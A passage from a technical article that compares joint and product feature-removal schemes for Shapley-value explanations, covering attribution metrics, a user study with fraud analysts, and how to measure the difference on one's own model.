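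Their deletion and insertion tests track the uncertainty of the model's prediction instead of its loss. They also calculate the deletion result so that *lower* is better, the reverse of Covert and colleagues' convention. The other three measures are average ranks among the eight versions, where 1 is best:

- *Sparsity* measures how much of the total score a few features receive.
- *Sensitivity* measures how much the scores change after a small change to the input, relative to the change in output.
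- *Contrastivity* measures how much the scores differ between inputs on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

| Measure | Joint | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 0.75 ± 0.09 |
| Sparsity rank | 4.40 ± 1.34 | 4.98 ± 1.95 |
| Sensitivity rank | 3.66 ± 1.57 | 3.51 ± 1.50 |
| Contrastivity rank | 4.14 ± 1.93 | 5.38 ± 1.22 |

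The ± figures are bootstrapped standard deviations. Deletion and insertion show no difference between the schemes, and the differences in rank are small compared with the spread. The largest difference, in contrastivity, favors joint removal. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report that the two versions generally ranked features similarly.

Averages over ten models could hide a large gap in one of them. The fraud data, with 54 features, would be the most interesting case, but these figures don't report it separately. Half of the models are logistic regressions, for which the two schemes give the same scores if the scores explain the log-odds.

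### Whether people notice

The audit also tested the explanations on 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. In 3,735 case reviews, they decided whether a case was risky, said how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The screen showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores, and short written reasons. The version of the Shapley scores varied at random, and some cases had no explanation. This made nine conditions, with about 415 reviews each if the reviews were spread evenly.

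| Outcome | Joint | Product | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a correct decision | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.19 ± 0.23 | No explanation |
| Odds of higher confidence | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | No explanation |
| Odds of a "clear" rating | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 1.52 ± 0.19 | Average explanation |
| Median decision time | 1.01 ± 0.04 | 1.06 ± 0.05 | No explanation |

A value of 1 means no difference, and the ± figures are standard errors. None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The size of the model's own error mattered much more, with an odds ratio of 0.19.

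Participants rated product removal the clearest of the eight versions, and its odds ratio of 1.52 is the only value in the table that differs significantly from 1. If participants called an average explanation clear 60% of the time, they would call one using product removal clear about 70% of the time, and one using joint removal, with an estimated odds ratio of 1.18, about 64% of the time.

This doesn't establish that product removal is clearer than joint removal, because one version can give a significant result and the other a nonsignificant one even if the two don't differ. The ratio of the two estimates is 1.52 / 1.18, or about 1.3. Treating the estimates as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 0.9 to 1.8 for the ratio, which includes 1. Product removal was also the best of eight versions, and the best of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

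The scores may also be inaccurate. To show explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley scores instead of calculating them for each case. The networks' top feature matched that of a careful KernelSHAP calculation for 80% of inputs under joint removal and 82% under product removal. So in roughly one case in five, the first bar on the chart may have shown the wrong feature for the removal scheme being used. These errors may be as large as the difference between the schemes.

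Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that people may find explanations easier to follow when they are true to the model. But joint removal is true to the model in the same sense, so this can't explain why product removal would give clearer explanations.

Conditional removal raised the odds of higher confidence by a factor of 1.58 without making decisions more accurate. This is the more worrying result for anyone who shows scores to decision-makers. The increases in confidence for joint and product removal were smaller and might be due to chance.

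In the same study, none of the numerical measures was positively associated with how clear an explanation seemed or how confident people felt, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. A better deletion result, like that of joint removal on MNIST, is therefore no reason to expect that people will find the scores clearer.

### Measuring the gap on another model

The studies suggest that switching between joint and product removal usually changes a small tabular model's scores only slightly, though sometimes enough to reorder features with similar scores. The change is much larger on images, where dependence and interactions are both strong. Wide tables with many category columns and engineered features fall somewhere between, but these studies provide little evidence about them.

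Other choices can have larger effects on tabular data. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, compared several removal methods on house prices in King County, Washington. For one house of 1,360 square feet, the floor area scored −$97,000 when they drew replacements without regard to the kept features and −$316,000 under conditional removal. Replacing the training data with a k-means summary also changed the top-weighted feature over the whole test set from the house's grade to its floor area. They didn't test joint and product removal separately, so their results are useful here only for judging the relative size of the differences above.

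An analyst can measure the difference on their own model by running shapiq under both schemes, at least twice each with different random seeds. Two runs of the same scheme differ only because of random sampling, so only a larger difference between the schemes is evidence that the choice matters.

Before calculating any scores, the analyst can use the base values to find a minimum distance between the two lists of scores. If the base values differ by G and the model has d features, the Euclidean distance between the lists is at least |G| / √d. For the income prediction, this minimum is 0.05 / √5, or 0.022, and the actual distance is 0.03. The minimum doesn't show whether the order of the features differs, so someone who reports the top three reasons for each decision should also count how often those three differ between the lists, in the kinds of cases the reports will cover.
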